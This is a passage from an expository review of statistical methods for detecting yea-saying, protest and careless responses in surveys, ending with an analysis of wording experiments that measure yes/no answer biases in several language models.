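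They applied the model to two surveys. In the Catawba survey, 915 people answered a question about a plan to protect water quality in the Catawba River basin in North and South Carolina, at one of eight prices from $5 to $250, and 68 percent said yes. The Saginaw survey asked about preserving wetlands in Michigan at six prices from $25 to $200. It has 281 answers, of which about 45 percent were yes. (The paper's text has 55 percent yes, but its estimates only make sense if yes and no are the other way round.)

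Caudill and colleagues first tried to split the Catawba noes and could not find two kinds. Splitting the yeses worked in both surveys:

| | Catawba | Saginaw |
|---|---|---|
| No | 32% | 55% |
| Firm yes | 42% (labelled Yes2) | 34% (labelled Yes1) |
| Doubtful yes | 26% (labelled Yes1) | 11% (labelled Yes2) |
| Effect of a higher price on no | +28 points | +28 points |
| Effect on firm yes | −37 points | −16 points (not significant) |
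| Effect on doubtful yes | +10 points | −12 points (not significant) |

The price effects for Catawba appear to be for each $100 increase in price. Those for Saginaw are for each increase in price by a factor of about 2.7, because that model uses the natural logarithm of the price.

Since the labels Yes1 and Yes2 are arbitrary, Caudill and colleagues decided after estimation which yeses were doubtful, by looking at the ten respondents most likely to belong to each group. In the Catawba survey, the ten likeliest Yes2 respondents had an average household income of about $133,000, all belonged to an environmental organisation, and their average bid was $23. The ten likeliest Yes1 respondents had an average income of about $64,000, none belonged to such an organisation, and their average bid was $82. In the Saginaw survey, the richer, more environmentally active group was Yes1, so the doubtful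 group is Yes2 rather than Yes1.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model calculated the probabilities from these same characteristics, so the ten most extreme respondents in each group were likely to differ on them. A person with an ordinary income who belongs to no environmental organisation can also mean yes to a bid of $82, which is about 0.13 percent of an income of $64,000.

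The Catawba estimates also allow a more charitable reading of the doubtful group. People were more likely to give a doubtful yes if they thought it important that friends and family use the river, or that the water stays clean regardless of their own use, and less likely if their own use mattered to them. Economists count the satisfaction of knowing that a river is clean as a real benefit, and measuring it is one of the main purposes of contingent valuation. These respondents also don't seem to agree with everything. The ten people most likely to belong to the group all rated other people's use and the river's existence as important reasons, but none rated their own use as important.

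In the three-class model, the share of yea-sayers is the same at every bid, but in the Catawba data the share of doubtful yeses rises with the price (though the effect is significant only at the 10 percent level). Both can be true, because some yea-sayers really would pay $10 and far fewer would pay $200, so their yeses are more often false at higher bids. In the earlier worked example, 15 percent of respondents are yea-sayers. If they value the wetland as everyone else does, false yeses would make up 2.5 percent of all answers at $10, 7.5 percent at $50 and almost 15 percent at $200. On this reading, the 26 percent in the Catawba survey is an average over the bids, and the share of yea-sayers would have to be higher than 26 percent.

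In the Saginaw data, none of the variables had a significant effect on the probability of a doubtful yes. Caudill and colleagues find this somewhat troubling and suggest that these respondents may have answered at random. 281 answers may also simply be too few for a model with this many unknowns.

### Asking people how sure they are

Economists often look for doubtful yeses by asking respondents how certain they are. Caudill and colleagues review experiments that compared hypothetical answers with real payments. Counting only the confident yeses often made the two match, but the confidence required varied. Champ and colleagues (1997) had to count only people who chose 10 on a ten-point scale. Champ and Bishop (2001) got a match with 8 or higher, and two later studies with 7 or higher. In an experiment with verbal categories, counting only those who were "absolutely sure" gave a lower value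 than people's real payments implied. A researcher without real payments for comparison therefore doesn't know where to put the cutoff.

Researchers can also try to prevent doubtful yeses, for example by telling respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asking them to answer as if the payment were real (a "cheap talk" script). Cummings and Taylor (1999) found that their script eliminated the gap between hypothetical and real payments. Other researchers found that such scripts worked only at high bids or only for people who knew little about the good, and some found no effect.

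The Saginaw survey included a certainty question, which gave Caudill and colleagues a way to check their classes. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how sure they were that they would make the donation. Caudill and colleagues counted a yes with a rating of 7 or more as firm and a yes with a lower rating as doubtful, then compared this with the model's predictions:

| Answer, according to the certainty question | Average predicted probability of that answer among people who gave it | Among everyone else |
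|---|---|---|
| Firm yes | 41% | 26% |
| Doubtful yes | 12% | 7.5% |
| No | 64% | 36% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and Caudill and colleagues conclude that the model detects people who overstate what they would pay. But the match is loose, because for people who reported doubt about their yes, the model gave a doubtful yes an average probability of only 12 percent. Also, "everyone else" includes all the people who said no, so a model that could only tell likely yeses from likely noes would also do well in the row for firm yeses. A better test would compare firm and doubtful yeses among only the people who said yes, but the paper doesn't report one.

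A certainty rating is also a survey answer, so someone who says yes to please an interviewer may claim to be sure for the same reason. The follow-up question is better at identifying people who have doubts than at identifying people who agree out of habit.

People's uncertainty about their own values can also explain some of the yeses at high prices. Hanemann and Kanninen describe work by Li and Mattsson, who asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 percent and used the ratings to separate this uncertainty from real differences in value. In a related study of hunters who considered offers for their goose-hunting permits, the uncertainty was close to zero when the offers were real but substantial when they were hypothetical. Allowing for it brought the hypothetical valuation much closer to the real one. Uncertainty makes the share of yeses fall less steeply as the price rises, much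 as a mixture of yea-sayers and nay-sayers does, so a class model that leaves it out may classify uncertain people as yea-sayers.

### Six rules that compete with weighing the price

Surveys that ask each person several questions give a class model more data on each respondent. *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs* (Leamer and Lustig, 2017) reanalysed a 2009 US government survey about eight threatened or endangered marine species, including the Hawaiian monk seal and the smalltooth sawfish. The survey asked each respondent to choose between options A, B and C three times. Option A was always the status quo, with no new protection and no cost. Options B and C each improved the status of at least one species, at a cost to the household every year for ten years. Leamer and Lustig used the answers of the 11,459 people who made all three choices.

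Their model has a class of people who weigh costs against benefits. The other classes follow six simple rules: always choose A, always choose B, always choose C, choose the option with the most steps of improvement (from "endangered" to "threatened" is one step), choose the cheaper of the two improvements, or choose at random. The table combines the two rules for always choosing B or C, as Leamer and Lustig do:

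| Class | Estimated share | People whose three choices all fit the rule | Average willingness to pay of those who weigh costs, if the model omits this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh costs and benefits | 22.4% | – | – |
| Always A (status quo) | 24.6% | 27.0% | $39.38 |
| Most steps of improvement | 12.4% | 24.4% | $59.03 |
| Cheaper improvement | 8.7% | 18.2% | $20.48 |
| Always B or always C | 4.2% | 16.7% | $18.70 |
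| Random | 27.8% | – | $33.44 |

An estimated 22.4 percent of the sample weigh costs and benefits. (The chapter's introduction and conclusion give 23.4 percent.) Members of the random class choose the status quo only 4.7 percent of the time and otherwise pick improvement B or C about equally often. Leamer and Lustig call them "random environmentalists". Together with the people who follow the rules about steps and costs, they make up 48.9 percent of the sample, and almost all of them choose one of the improvements however expensive both are. This is the closest thing in the survey to yea-saying, and it is about twice as common as always choosing the status quo.

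The model can estimate these shares because respondents saw very different offers, with 44 versions of the survey and 16 sub-versions of each. People who weigh costs should choose A more often when B and C are expensive. If prices barely affect the share who choose A all three times, the model attributes most of those answers to the rule. That is why it assigns 24.6 of the 27.0 percent who always chose A to the status quo class.

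The other rules overlap much more. For example, with the estimated probabilities, about 22 percent of the class that picks an improvement at random would pick the same letter three times, which is 6 percent of the whole sample. This helps explain why 16.7 percent of people always chose B or always chose C, but the model assigns only 4.2 percent to those rules.

Estimated willingness to pay depends heavily on which rules the model includes. With no rules, the model assumes everyone weighs costs and benefits, and the average is $21.34 a year. Adding only the always-A class raises it to $51.20, because people who never pay then get little weight while every acceptance still counts as a real willingness to pay. Adding the rest of the rules lowers it to $17.28. In this survey, removing only the nay-sayers changed the estimate much more than removing both nay-sayers and yea-sayers.

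Omitting a class can also change what the others mean. When Leamer and Lustig left out the always-A class, the rate of status quo choices in the random class rose from 4.7 to 96.1 percent, making it a class of nay-sayers. Most of the earlier "random environmentalists" moved into the class of respondents who weigh costs, where their indifference to price raised willingness to pay to $39.38.

Leamer and Lustig sum this up as "credibility and fragility". An analysis that assumes everyone weighs costs is not credible, since models with rules fit the choices much better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. But the results are fragile because they depend on a list of rules, and other researchers might have chosen different ones. Adding more rules is risky because each person makes only three choices, so some people who do weigh costs will match a rule by chance, and more will probably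 do so as the list grows.

The value for the whole population rests on a further assumption. Leamer and Lustig multiply $17.28 by the share of people who weigh costs, which gives $3.87 per household. This assigns a value of zero to everyone else, on the grounds that their answers provide no evidence of what they would pay. If those people value the species as much as the others do, the figure is $17.28. The class model can't be used to choose between the two figures, because it discards the answers that might have revealed these people's values.

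Leamer and Lustig cite a similar finding by Campbell and colleagues, who studied landscape improvements in Ireland. A class model implied that 65 percent of respondents in that study ignored costs. Allowing for this lowered the estimates of willingness to pay from $163–$221 to $49–$109.

### Protesters and careless respondents

People who always choose the status quo (option A) may be what economists call protesters, people who refuse to pay because they object to the tax, the government or the survey itself, whatever they think of the good. Researchers usually identify them with follow-up questions. In an earlier analysis of the marine species survey, Wallmo and Lew excluded 2,800 people who had chosen the status quo three times and whose other answers suggested a protest. Leamer and Lustig found that this exclusion gave an average willingness to pay of $45.80, close to the $51.20 from the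 model with an always-A class and no follow-up questions. So the two methods identify roughly the same people as nay-sayers, although both start from the same set of people who chose A every time.

*Protesting or Justifying?* (Cunha-e-Sá, Madureira and colleagues, 2010) includes the follow-up questions in the class model itself. In 2006, interviewers asked 706 visitors to the Alto Douro wine region in Portugal whether they would pay between €10 and €100 a year, on top of income tax, to preserve its traditional landscape. Only 32 percent said yes. All respondents then rated their agreement with 15 statements, five of which expressed distrust or unfairness, such as "I think the money will be used for other purposes". The model divides the sample into two classes using the yes/no answers and the ratings of those five statements.

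The model assigns 24 percent of the sample to a protest class with a median willingness to pay of €8, compared with €13.4 for everyone else. The estimated curves imply that about 44 percent of protesters would pay €10 and 7 percent would pay €100, compared with 54 percent and 25 percent of the others. The protesters are therefore not nay-sayers in the strict sense, and a model that forced them to say no at every bid would misdescribe them.

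Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues also worried that people who refuse to pay will then exaggerate their objections to avoid looking stingy. Their model allows for this by letting the yes/no answer affect the ratings, and they found that people who refused did agree more with the protest statements, whichever class they were in. Without this correction, the model wrongly counts some ordinary refusals as protests. The protest class is only slightly larger without it, at 26 percent, but the medians move to €6.4 and €17.8, which more than doubles the gap between the classes.

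Acquiescence could also distort the ratings. All five statements express protest, so someone who tends to agree with statements regardless of content would look like a protester. The model leaves out the questionnaire's four statements in favour of paying. If the supposed protesters agreed with those too, the class would partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

Some respondents neither object nor try to please, and just click through the survey. *Fitting garbage class mixed logit models in Stata* (Jonker, 2024) describes a model with a separate "garbage class" for them. In its example, 750 people from a commercial survey panel chose 13 times between two medical tests that differed in speed, convenience and reliability. The model assumes that members of the garbage class ignore these features and are equally likely to choose either test each time. Any sequence of 13 choices then has a probability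 of 1 in 8,192, whether it is the left-hand test every time or a mix of both. The class therefore groups together people who ignore the content, and does not separate those who favour one response from those who answer at random.

The estimated garbage class contains 34 percent of the sample, and including it changes the conclusions about everyone else. In the ordinary model, people who cared more about speed also seemed to care more about convenience and reliability. With the garbage class, they cared less about convenience, which Jonker finds more plausible. The earlier pattern came from mixing people who cared about all three features with people who cared about none.

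But even with 13 answers per person, the estimated size of the garbage class depends partly on a starting assumption. Jonker's method is Bayesian and by default assumes a 50 percent probability that each respondent belongs to the class. Jonker notes that commercial samples usually contain only 10 to 25 percent low-quality respondents. Lowering the starting probability to 20 percent reduces the estimated share from 34 to 28 percent. It also makes preferences among the remaining respondents look weaker, though the signs of the main results stay the same.

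### Respondents who value the good above every bid

In the marine species survey, estimated willingness to pay can depend heavily on how the model treats people like the bird-watcher, whose sincere yeses look like yea-saying. Someone willing to pay several hundred dollars a year to save whales would tend to choose the option with the most improvement every time, as members of the "most steps" class do. If the model includes that class, it gives these people's answers little weight, and the average willingness to pay among those who weigh costs is $17.28. Without the class, many of them are treated as people who weigh costs but don't mind paying, and the average rises to $59.03.

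The model fits better with a class for people who ignore costs, but this doesn't prove that the people in that class ignore them. Leamer and Lustig assume that, among people who weigh costs, the value of each improvement follows a bell curve. A group that values an improvement far more than average would not fit that curve, so the model may put them in the extra class even if they do weigh costs.

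Brown and colleagues raise the same possibility about a survey on mosquito control in Madison, Wisconsin. Respondents chose between the status quo and programmes to reduce the nuisance from mosquitoes and the risk of West Nile virus. The class model put 46 percent of them in a class that never chooses the status quo. Brown and colleagues suggest that the natural explanation is a strong preference for the programmes. Some people may be willing to pay so much more than the prices in the survey that they behave as if the status quo were not an option. The paper does not set out to test this explanation against others, but it has some unusual evidence that bears on it.

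Entomologists had measured the density of mosquitoes around respondents' homes. People with more mosquitoes nearby were more likely to belong to the class that never chooses the status quo. Yea-saying can't affect mosquito density, and there is no obvious reason why yea-sayers would live near more mosquitoes, so at least some members of the class seem to be responding to the content of the question. People who reported spending more time indoors were also more likely to belong to the class, which is harder to interpret. They may stay in because of the mosquitoes, but one might equally expect people who spend more time outside to want the programmes more.

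Another 15 percent of the sample always kept the status quo when the risk of West Nile virus was low or medium, but weighed the options when it was high. If the survey had asked only about low risks, these people would have looked like nay-sayers.

Evidence like the mosquito counts could separate enthusiasts from yea-sayers because it affects how much the good is worth to a person but not how that person answers surveys. Income and membership of an environmental organisation, which Caudill and colleagues relied on, are less suitable because they may be related to response style as well as to value. For example, acquiescence tends to be more common among people with less education, who also tend to earn less. Even a good variable of this kind shows only that the always-yes class contains some enthusiasts, not how many of the 46 percent they are. The model can't distinguish an enthusiast from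 a yea-sayer if both have the same mosquito count and reject the status quo every time.

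## Separating style from content in attitude questionnaires

Most yes/no questions that researchers ask language models are about opinions or personality, so they have no price to vary. The closest precedent in research on people is the balanced scale, a questionnaire in which about half the items are reversed. Psychologists and sociologists usually analyse such scales with factors instead of classes. A factor is an unobserved quantity that differs between people by degree and affects many answers, such as how strongly someone wants cars out of the city centre or how readily they agree with things.

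### A factor for style

The standard model gives each person one factor for content and another for style. For an item and its reversal, it can be written as:

Leaning toward yes on the item = λθ + α − β₁

Leaning toward yes on the reversal = −λθ + α − β₂

Here θ is the person's opinion, α is their style, and λ (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects the opinion. The two βs are the same for everyone and allow one wording to be harder to accept than the other. A person says yes if the leaning plus random noise is above zero. The content loading changes sign on the reversal but the style term doesn't, so adding the two lines cancels the opinion and subtracting them cancels the style.

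Researchers see only the answers, so they estimate the factors from how the answers vary together. Suppose opinion contributes a variance of 1 to each leaning, style contributes 0.2, and the two are unrelated. Two items worded in the same direction then have a covariance of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and two items worded in opposite directions have a covariance of −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The average of these two covariances is 0.2, which is the variance from style. If every item is worded in the same direction, all the covariances are 1.2, and researchers can't tell from the data how much of that is style.

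Billiet and McClendon (2000), in *Modeling acquiescence in measurement models for two balanced sets of items*, developed a well-known version of this model, in which the two sets cover different topics. A style factor that affects both sets equally is unlikely to be leftover opinion about one topic, but it could still be something other than acquiescence. Havan, Kohút and Halama (2022), in *Time Stability of Acquiescence as Estimated by Manifest and Latent Approaches*, list the checks that Billiet and McClendon and later researchers have used. The factor should improve the model's fit, it should have a smaller variance and smaller loadings than the content factors, and people who score high on it should agree with more items overall. The last check is nearly circular if the agreements come from the same answers that produced the factor, so Havan and colleagues count agreements from a different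 occasion.

A much simpler measure gives almost the same result. On a balanced questionnaire, a researcher can average each person's answers without recoding the reversed items, so that the opinions roughly cancel out. Plieninger and Heck calculated both measures for 500 German students and found a correlation of 0.96.

The model also usually assumes that style is unrelated to content, which may be false. In Plieninger and Heck's model, which treats acquiescence differently, students who acquiesced more scored lower on honesty-humility (r = −0.36). How much this matters depends on the research question. In *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, Plieninger (2018) simulated questionnaires contaminated by response styles and analysed them without correction. The bias was often small or negligible, but it grew with stronger correlations between style and trait.

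### A shift in every answer or a separate process

In the factor model, style nudges every answer. Plieninger and Heck propose instead that acquiescence fully determines some answers and leaves the rest alone. With probability a, a person agrees whatever the item is about, and otherwise the person answers by content. If t is the probability that answering by content leads to a yes on the item, then for yes/no questions:

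Pr(yes to the item) = a + (1 − a) × t

Pr(yes to the reversal) = a + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

This is the three-class formula without nay-sayers, applied to a single person. A model with a class of strict yea-sayers is the extreme case where a is one for yea-sayers and zero for everyone else.

The shift and mixture accounts can make the same predictions about undecided people but different ones about people with firm views. In this invented example, both predict that an undecided person says yes to either wording 60 percent of the time, which requires a to be 20 percent in the mixture account.

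| Chance of yes to the item, by content alone | Shift: yes to item | Shift: yes to reversal | Mixture: yes to item | Mixture: yes to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% | 27% | 84% | 36% |
| 95% | 97% | 7% | 96% | 24% |

A firm supporter says yes to the reversal 7 percent of the time under the shift account and 24 percent under the mixture account. Under the shift account, a strong opinion outweighs the style, so the net yes tendency falls from 20 points to 13 and then to 4. Under the mixture account, it is 20 points in every row because opinion has no effect once the person has started agreeing automatically. Peabody's idea that people agree by default when uncertain fits the shift account better.

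The accounts also treat nay-saying differently. In the shift model it is negative yea-saying, so nobody can have both habits. In the mixture model, the opposite of acquiescence is no acquiescence, and nay-saying would need a second process with its own probability. Plieninger and Heck point out that the shift account implies a strong negative correlation between measures of the two habits, but two earlier studies they cite found correlations of 0.28 and −0.16. This is evidence against a pure shift, although a positive correlation could also arise because some people avoid the midpoint and therefore both agree and disagree more often. With plain yes/no items this comparison needs reversed pairs, because every answer that isn't a yes is a no, so the two counts always have a correlation of −1.

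Plieninger and Heck applied their model to the 500 students' answers to a 96-item personality questionnaire, which had 48 reversed items and a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Adding acquiescence to the model improved its fit, but the estimated chance of an acquiescent answer from an average student was only about 3 percent per item. For one unusual item it was 14 percent, rising to 25 percent for a student one standard deviation above average in acquiescence. Acquiescent answers were almost always "agree" rather than "strongly agree". Correcting for response styles changed the correlations between the six personality traits by at most 0.05.

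The choice of account had a larger effect on who counted as acquiescent. Students' scores on the mixture model correlated only 0.36 with their scores on the standard factor model. The correlation rose to 0.75 when Plieninger and Heck built a shift version with the same structure as their own model, so some of the disagreement came from other differences between the two original models. They don't claim to have ruled out the shift account. But a researcher trying to identify individual yea-sayers could get quite different lists from the mixture model and the standard factor model, even with 96 answers per person.

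### Classes and styles in the same model

A model can also combine latent classes with style factors. Guy Moors, later with Natalia Kieruj, developed latent class factor models for attitude scales, in which each factor has a few ordered levels instead of a continuous range. In *Protest Attitudes and Stated Preferences*, Cunha-e-Sá, Nunes and Otrachshenko use a related design with a continuous style factor inside each class. They returned to the 706 visitors to the Alto Douro wine region and let people in the same class differ in how they used the agree/disagree scale.

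This model has three classes. People in the first have few protest attitudes and a median willingness to pay of €34.12, while those in the second have more protest attitudes and a median of €8.29. In the third class, answers did not depend significantly on the price, which Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues interpret as a sign that these people do not value the landscape. The scale-use factor had no significant relation to willingness to pay in any class, so on their account people can use the scale differently and still value the landscape equally.

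This factor is probably not purely a style, though. A general habit of agreeing should affect all the statements, but in the first class the factor loaded significantly on only three, all about trust in institutions. People who had visited the region more than once scored higher on it. Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues say this is because repeat visitors care more about preservation and therefore about the institutions responsible for it, which would make the factor at least partly a measure of opinion. The equal loadings in Billiet and McClendon's model guard against this problem, but they require assuming that style affects every item to the same degree.

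Another approach is to let classes form freely and then see whether any look like response styles. A standard latent class model of a long questionnaire is hard to read because it estimates a separate yes probability for every item in every class. Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses*, simplify such a model after fitting it. For each item, their method groups classes with similar probabilities and gives each group a single value, using a penalty for extra values to decide when to stop grouping. It then refits the model. In a simulated example with four classes, the first estimates for one item were 14, 10, 8 and 88 percent. The method replaced them with 11 percent for the first three classes and 88 percent for the fourth, close to the true values of 10 and 90.

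Xu and colleagues fitted latent class models to 737 people's answers to 56 items about how well they managed work, family and social life. Some items were about limitations and others about abilities, with answers from "never" to "always". They recoded every answer as severe or not severe, so that "often limited" and "rarely able" both counted as severe. The best model had eight classes, the largest number they tried. The classes differed mostly in severity, with the average chance of a severe answer rising from 5 percent in the mildest class to 98 percent in the most severe.

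But the classes also differed in how their members responded to the wording of the items. People in class 3 (7.5 percent of the sample) tended to report frequent limitations in their social life but not a matching lack of ability. A habit of choosing "often" regardless of the statement would produce this pattern. People in class 7 (11.7 percent) tended to do the opposite, giving the most severe answers to many of the ability items but less extreme ones to items about social and leisure limitations, as people with a habit of choosing "rarely" would. Xu and colleagues conclude that the classes reflect both real differences in functioning and differences in how people respond to positive and negative wording. They don't label any class as yea-sayers, and real differences could explain part of the pattern, since someone can feel limited and still manage.

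In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, Wallin and Huang (2026) look for hidden groups in which the items work differently, so that people with the same trait level answer differently depending on their group. They analysed 4,967 people's answers to 14 statements about being analytical and tough-minded, from an online personality test. The best model had two classes, the smaller containing 10.9 percent of the sample. Eight items were 6 to 30 percent more weakly related to the trait in the smaller class than in the larger one, and none were more strongly related. Careless answering or a different understanding of the statements could produce this pattern. Wallin and Huang found that class membership was related to gender, but they stress that the classes are groups in a model and that interpreting them requires outside evidence.

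Wallin and Huang's method would be a poor way to find yea-sayers on this scale. If one class agrees more with every statement, the model can fit this either as a shift in all the items or as a higher average level of the trait. To choose between these, Wallin and Huang assume that most items work the same way in both classes. Agreement with any of the 14 statements counts as tough-mindedness, so a class of yea-sayers would probably be misread as unusually tough-minded people. The assumption also looks doubtful here, since ten of the 14 items differed between the classes in some way.

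### Stability over time and across topics

A style factor estimated on one occasion could still reflect a passing mood. Billiet and Davidov (2008) therefore followed the same Belgian respondents from 1995 to 1999, using balanced sets of items on perceived ethnic threat and on political distrust. Havan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between the style factors four years apart. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues, 2016) used items drawn at random from a large German panel study. Havan and colleagues report correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 for this paper.

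Havan and colleagues gave 443 Slovak adults a balanced 60-item personality questionnaire in November 2018 and again in October 2020. Acquiescence on the two occasions correlated at 0.50 when measured as the simple average of raw answers and at 0.55 when measured as a style factor. Both figures are higher than the 0.35 over four years in Krosnick's review. One likely reason is that factor models remove some of the random error that lowers correlations between simple scores. Acquiescence was still much less stable than personality in the same people, since the correlations for specific traits such as sociability and compassion, also estimated with factors, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. A correlation of 0.55 means that style on one occasion predicts only about 30 percent of the variation in style on the other.

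Evidence about stability across topics is more mixed. *Acquiescence in personality questionnaires* (Danner, Aichholzer and Rammstedt, 2015) compared acquiescence on personality and attitude items. According to Havan and colleagues, the correlation was higher when acquiescence was measured with factors than with simple averages, and stability over time was moderate. Plieninger and Heck cite this study as evidence that acquiescence is relatively stable across topics, but they also cite Ferrando and colleagues (2004), who found rather low consistency. In Plieninger and Heck's own data, students' acquiescence scores from the 16 honesty-humility items had a correlation of 0.70 with their scores from all 96 items. That overstates the consistency, because the 16 items are among the 96, and the model of all 96 items assumes that a person's style is the same for all six traits.

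### Misread negations

The main weakness of all these methods is that a person who overlooks a "not" can look like a yea-sayer. A happy person who misreads "I am not happy" as "I am happy" will agree with both statements, even without any general tendency to agree. Havan and colleagues cite Weijters and colleagues (2013), who argued that inconsistent answers to reversed items may come from such carelessness. Plieninger and Heck's results are consistent with this explanation, since students who acquiesced more also tended to be less conscientious, with a correlation of −0.24.

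Better fit doesn't show that a style factor measures a tendency to agree with everything. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, found that adding a style factor improved the fit for two common personality questionnaires and gave a clearer picture of the traits. But if all the items reflect the content equally well, a model in which people differ only in how they handle reversed items can fit exactly as well as one in which they lean toward agreeing, provided its two factors may be correlated. To see why, define a new content factor as the old one plus style. The regular items then depend only on the new factor, while the reversed items depend on it with the opposite sign, plus twice the style.

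Using both negations and opposites can separate the explanations. People with Messick's "acceptance" agree that they are happy and that they are sad, but Plieninger and Heck note that they should reject "not happy" and "not sad". Adding people who overlook "not" gives four patterns for someone who is in fact happy:

| Statement | Answers by content | Agrees with everything | Accepts any description | Overlooks "not" |
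|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am happy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I am not happy | no | yes | no | yes |
| I am sad | no | yes | yes | no |
| I am not sad | yes | yes | no | no |

A researcher who uses only the first two statements can't tell agreement with everything from misreading, and one who uses only the first and third can't tell it from acceptance. Using all four statements distinguishes all the patterns, at least for people who follow one pattern consistently.

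Misreading also produces a net yes tendency on popular statements and a net no tendency on unpopular ones. Suppose 10 percent of people overlook the "not" in "not happy". If 80 percent of the sample are happy, 8 percent will say yes to both "happy" and "not happy" and 2 percent will say no to both, a net yes tendency of 6 points. If only 20 percent are happy, the net yes tendency is −6 points. A general habit of agreeing would give a positive figure in both cases.

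Hill and Roberts's experiments allow a rough check on whether misreading explains the results. When they asked whether a little violence is sometimes needed, 24 percent endorsed the original claim. If people had only overlooked the reversal in the second version, most would have rejected what they took to be the original claim, and Hill and Roberts would have counted those rejections as endorsements. The figure should have risen, but it fell to 12 percent. Misreading may still have affected some answers, but it can't explain why the figure fell.

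To deal with careless answers, researchers have mixed items from different scales, since Weijters and colleagues found such answers more likely when items on the same subject follow one another. Researchers have also included attention checks, which tell people to choose a particular answer. Havan and colleagues excluded the roughly 10 percent of participants who failed these checks. The correlations of 0.50 and 0.55 come from the remaining participants, so gross inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the stable style, though milder carelessness could also be a stable habit.

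The textbook chapter *Acquiescence Bias* recommends writing items with opposite content where possible instead of just adding "not", which can confuse respondents. But Hill and Roberts found almost as much bias with looser rewordings as with simple negations, so avoiding negations probably wouldn't eliminate most of the bias. Opposite items also make it more likely that a respondent will sincerely answer no to both, since a person can be neither happy nor sad.

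## Wording experiments on language models

A person who has just agreed that they are happy will probably remember that answer when asked whether they are not happy, and may adjust the second answer to match. With a language model, a researcher can send each wording as a separate request, so the first answer can't affect the second. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answers still vary somewhat by chance, but any other difference comes from the wording.

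### Suggestive questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took 176 two-option questions from Pew Research Center surveys and turned each into a yes/no question that suggested one of the options. For example, one question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that" and mentioned only "more united". The researchers asked nine models each version 50 times and measured how much more often a model chose the suggested option in the yes/no version.

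Six of the nine models moved significantly toward yes, by between 2 and 19 points. One version of Llama 2 moved 12 points toward no, and the other two models showed no significant change. This looks like weak acquiescence, but changes that should not matter had effects of similar size. The suggestive wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice of the suggested option by 6 points, while typing errors and scrambled letters in the original questions lowered its choice of that option by 12 to 29 points. All nine models are several generations old.

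Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects to the wording "wouldn't you agree" because a yes to it does not always clearly mean agreement, and because negative phrases of this kind also change how people answer. The experiment also lacks reversed items. Every new question suggested the option that had originally come first, so a shift toward yes could come from the added phrase or from a habit of agreeing.

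### Five wordings of the same legal question

Braun's own experiment was much larger. It used 7,595 short texts from nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts are legal, but some of the tasks need no legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Braun asked about every text in five ways:

| Wording | Example | Answer that accepts the claim |
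|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What type of sentence is this? ("Definition" or "Other") | "Definition" |
| Yes/no | Is the sentence defining a term? | yes |
| Agree | Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | yes |
| Negated | Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | unclear |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term? | no |

Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o each answered every question once. In English, they accepted the claim less often in the yes/no wording than in the neutral one, the opposite of what a habit of agreeing should produce. Answers equivalent to the neutral wording's second option ("Other" in the example) rose by 31 to 203 percent with the yes/no wording, depending on the model, by 29 to 187 percent with "do you agree" and by 21 to 148 percent with "don't you agree".

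If the models were simply inclined to reject claims, the disagree wording should have reversed this pattern, because rejecting a claim then means answering "yes". Braun reports that "no" answers still increased for four of the five models, by 6 to 292 percent, and fell only for Llama 3.3 70B. Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish answers also changed with the wording, but without a clear pattern.

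### The baseline for the disagree question

The conclusion about the word "no" depends on Braun's choice of baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, Braun compares 1,390 noes to the disagree question with 479 choices of the second option in the neutral wording, which gives the increase of 190 percent. But answering no to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" means that the sentence is a definition, so it corresponds to the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral wording, so 1,390 noes is a decrease of 52 percent. With this baseline, all five models gave 31 to 85 percent fewer noes than expected, whereas a pull toward the word "no" would have produced more.

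A comparison of the yes/no and disagree wordings avoids the neutral question altogether. Braun did not calculate the net yes tendency (the two yes rates added together, minus 100 percent), but it follows from the published counts of 3,394 English answers per wording. The last column of this table is therefore a new calculation and not one of Braun's results:

| Model | Accepts the claim, neutral wording | Yes to the yes/no wording | Yes to the disagree wording | Net yes tendency |
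|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 59% | +18 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 78% | +17 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 53% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 92% | +29 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 57% | −7 points |

Four models tend toward yes, and GPT-4o tends slightly toward no. Pairing "do you agree" with "do you disagree" instead gives net yes tendencies of +26, +20, +28, +30 and −2 points. With the yes/no wording again, the net yes tendency ranges from +2 to +39 points in Polish, while in German it is negative for three models and positive for two.

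The neutral wording is a poor baseline. One task asks whether a contract clause restricts a party from soliciting the other side's customers. In the neutral wording, all five models chose "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, although only half of the clauses contain such a restriction. When Braun asked GPT-4o the same question as a yes/no question, it answered correctly for 80 of the 84. Much of the shift toward "no" in the yes/no wording may therefore be correct answers replacing errors made under the neutral wording.

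The correct answers make a better benchmark. The claim is true for 49.5 percent of the English texts, so a model that always answered correctly would answer yes about half the time to either wording. All five models answered yes too often to the disagree question. On the yes/no question, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma answered yes too often, and the other three did so too rarely.

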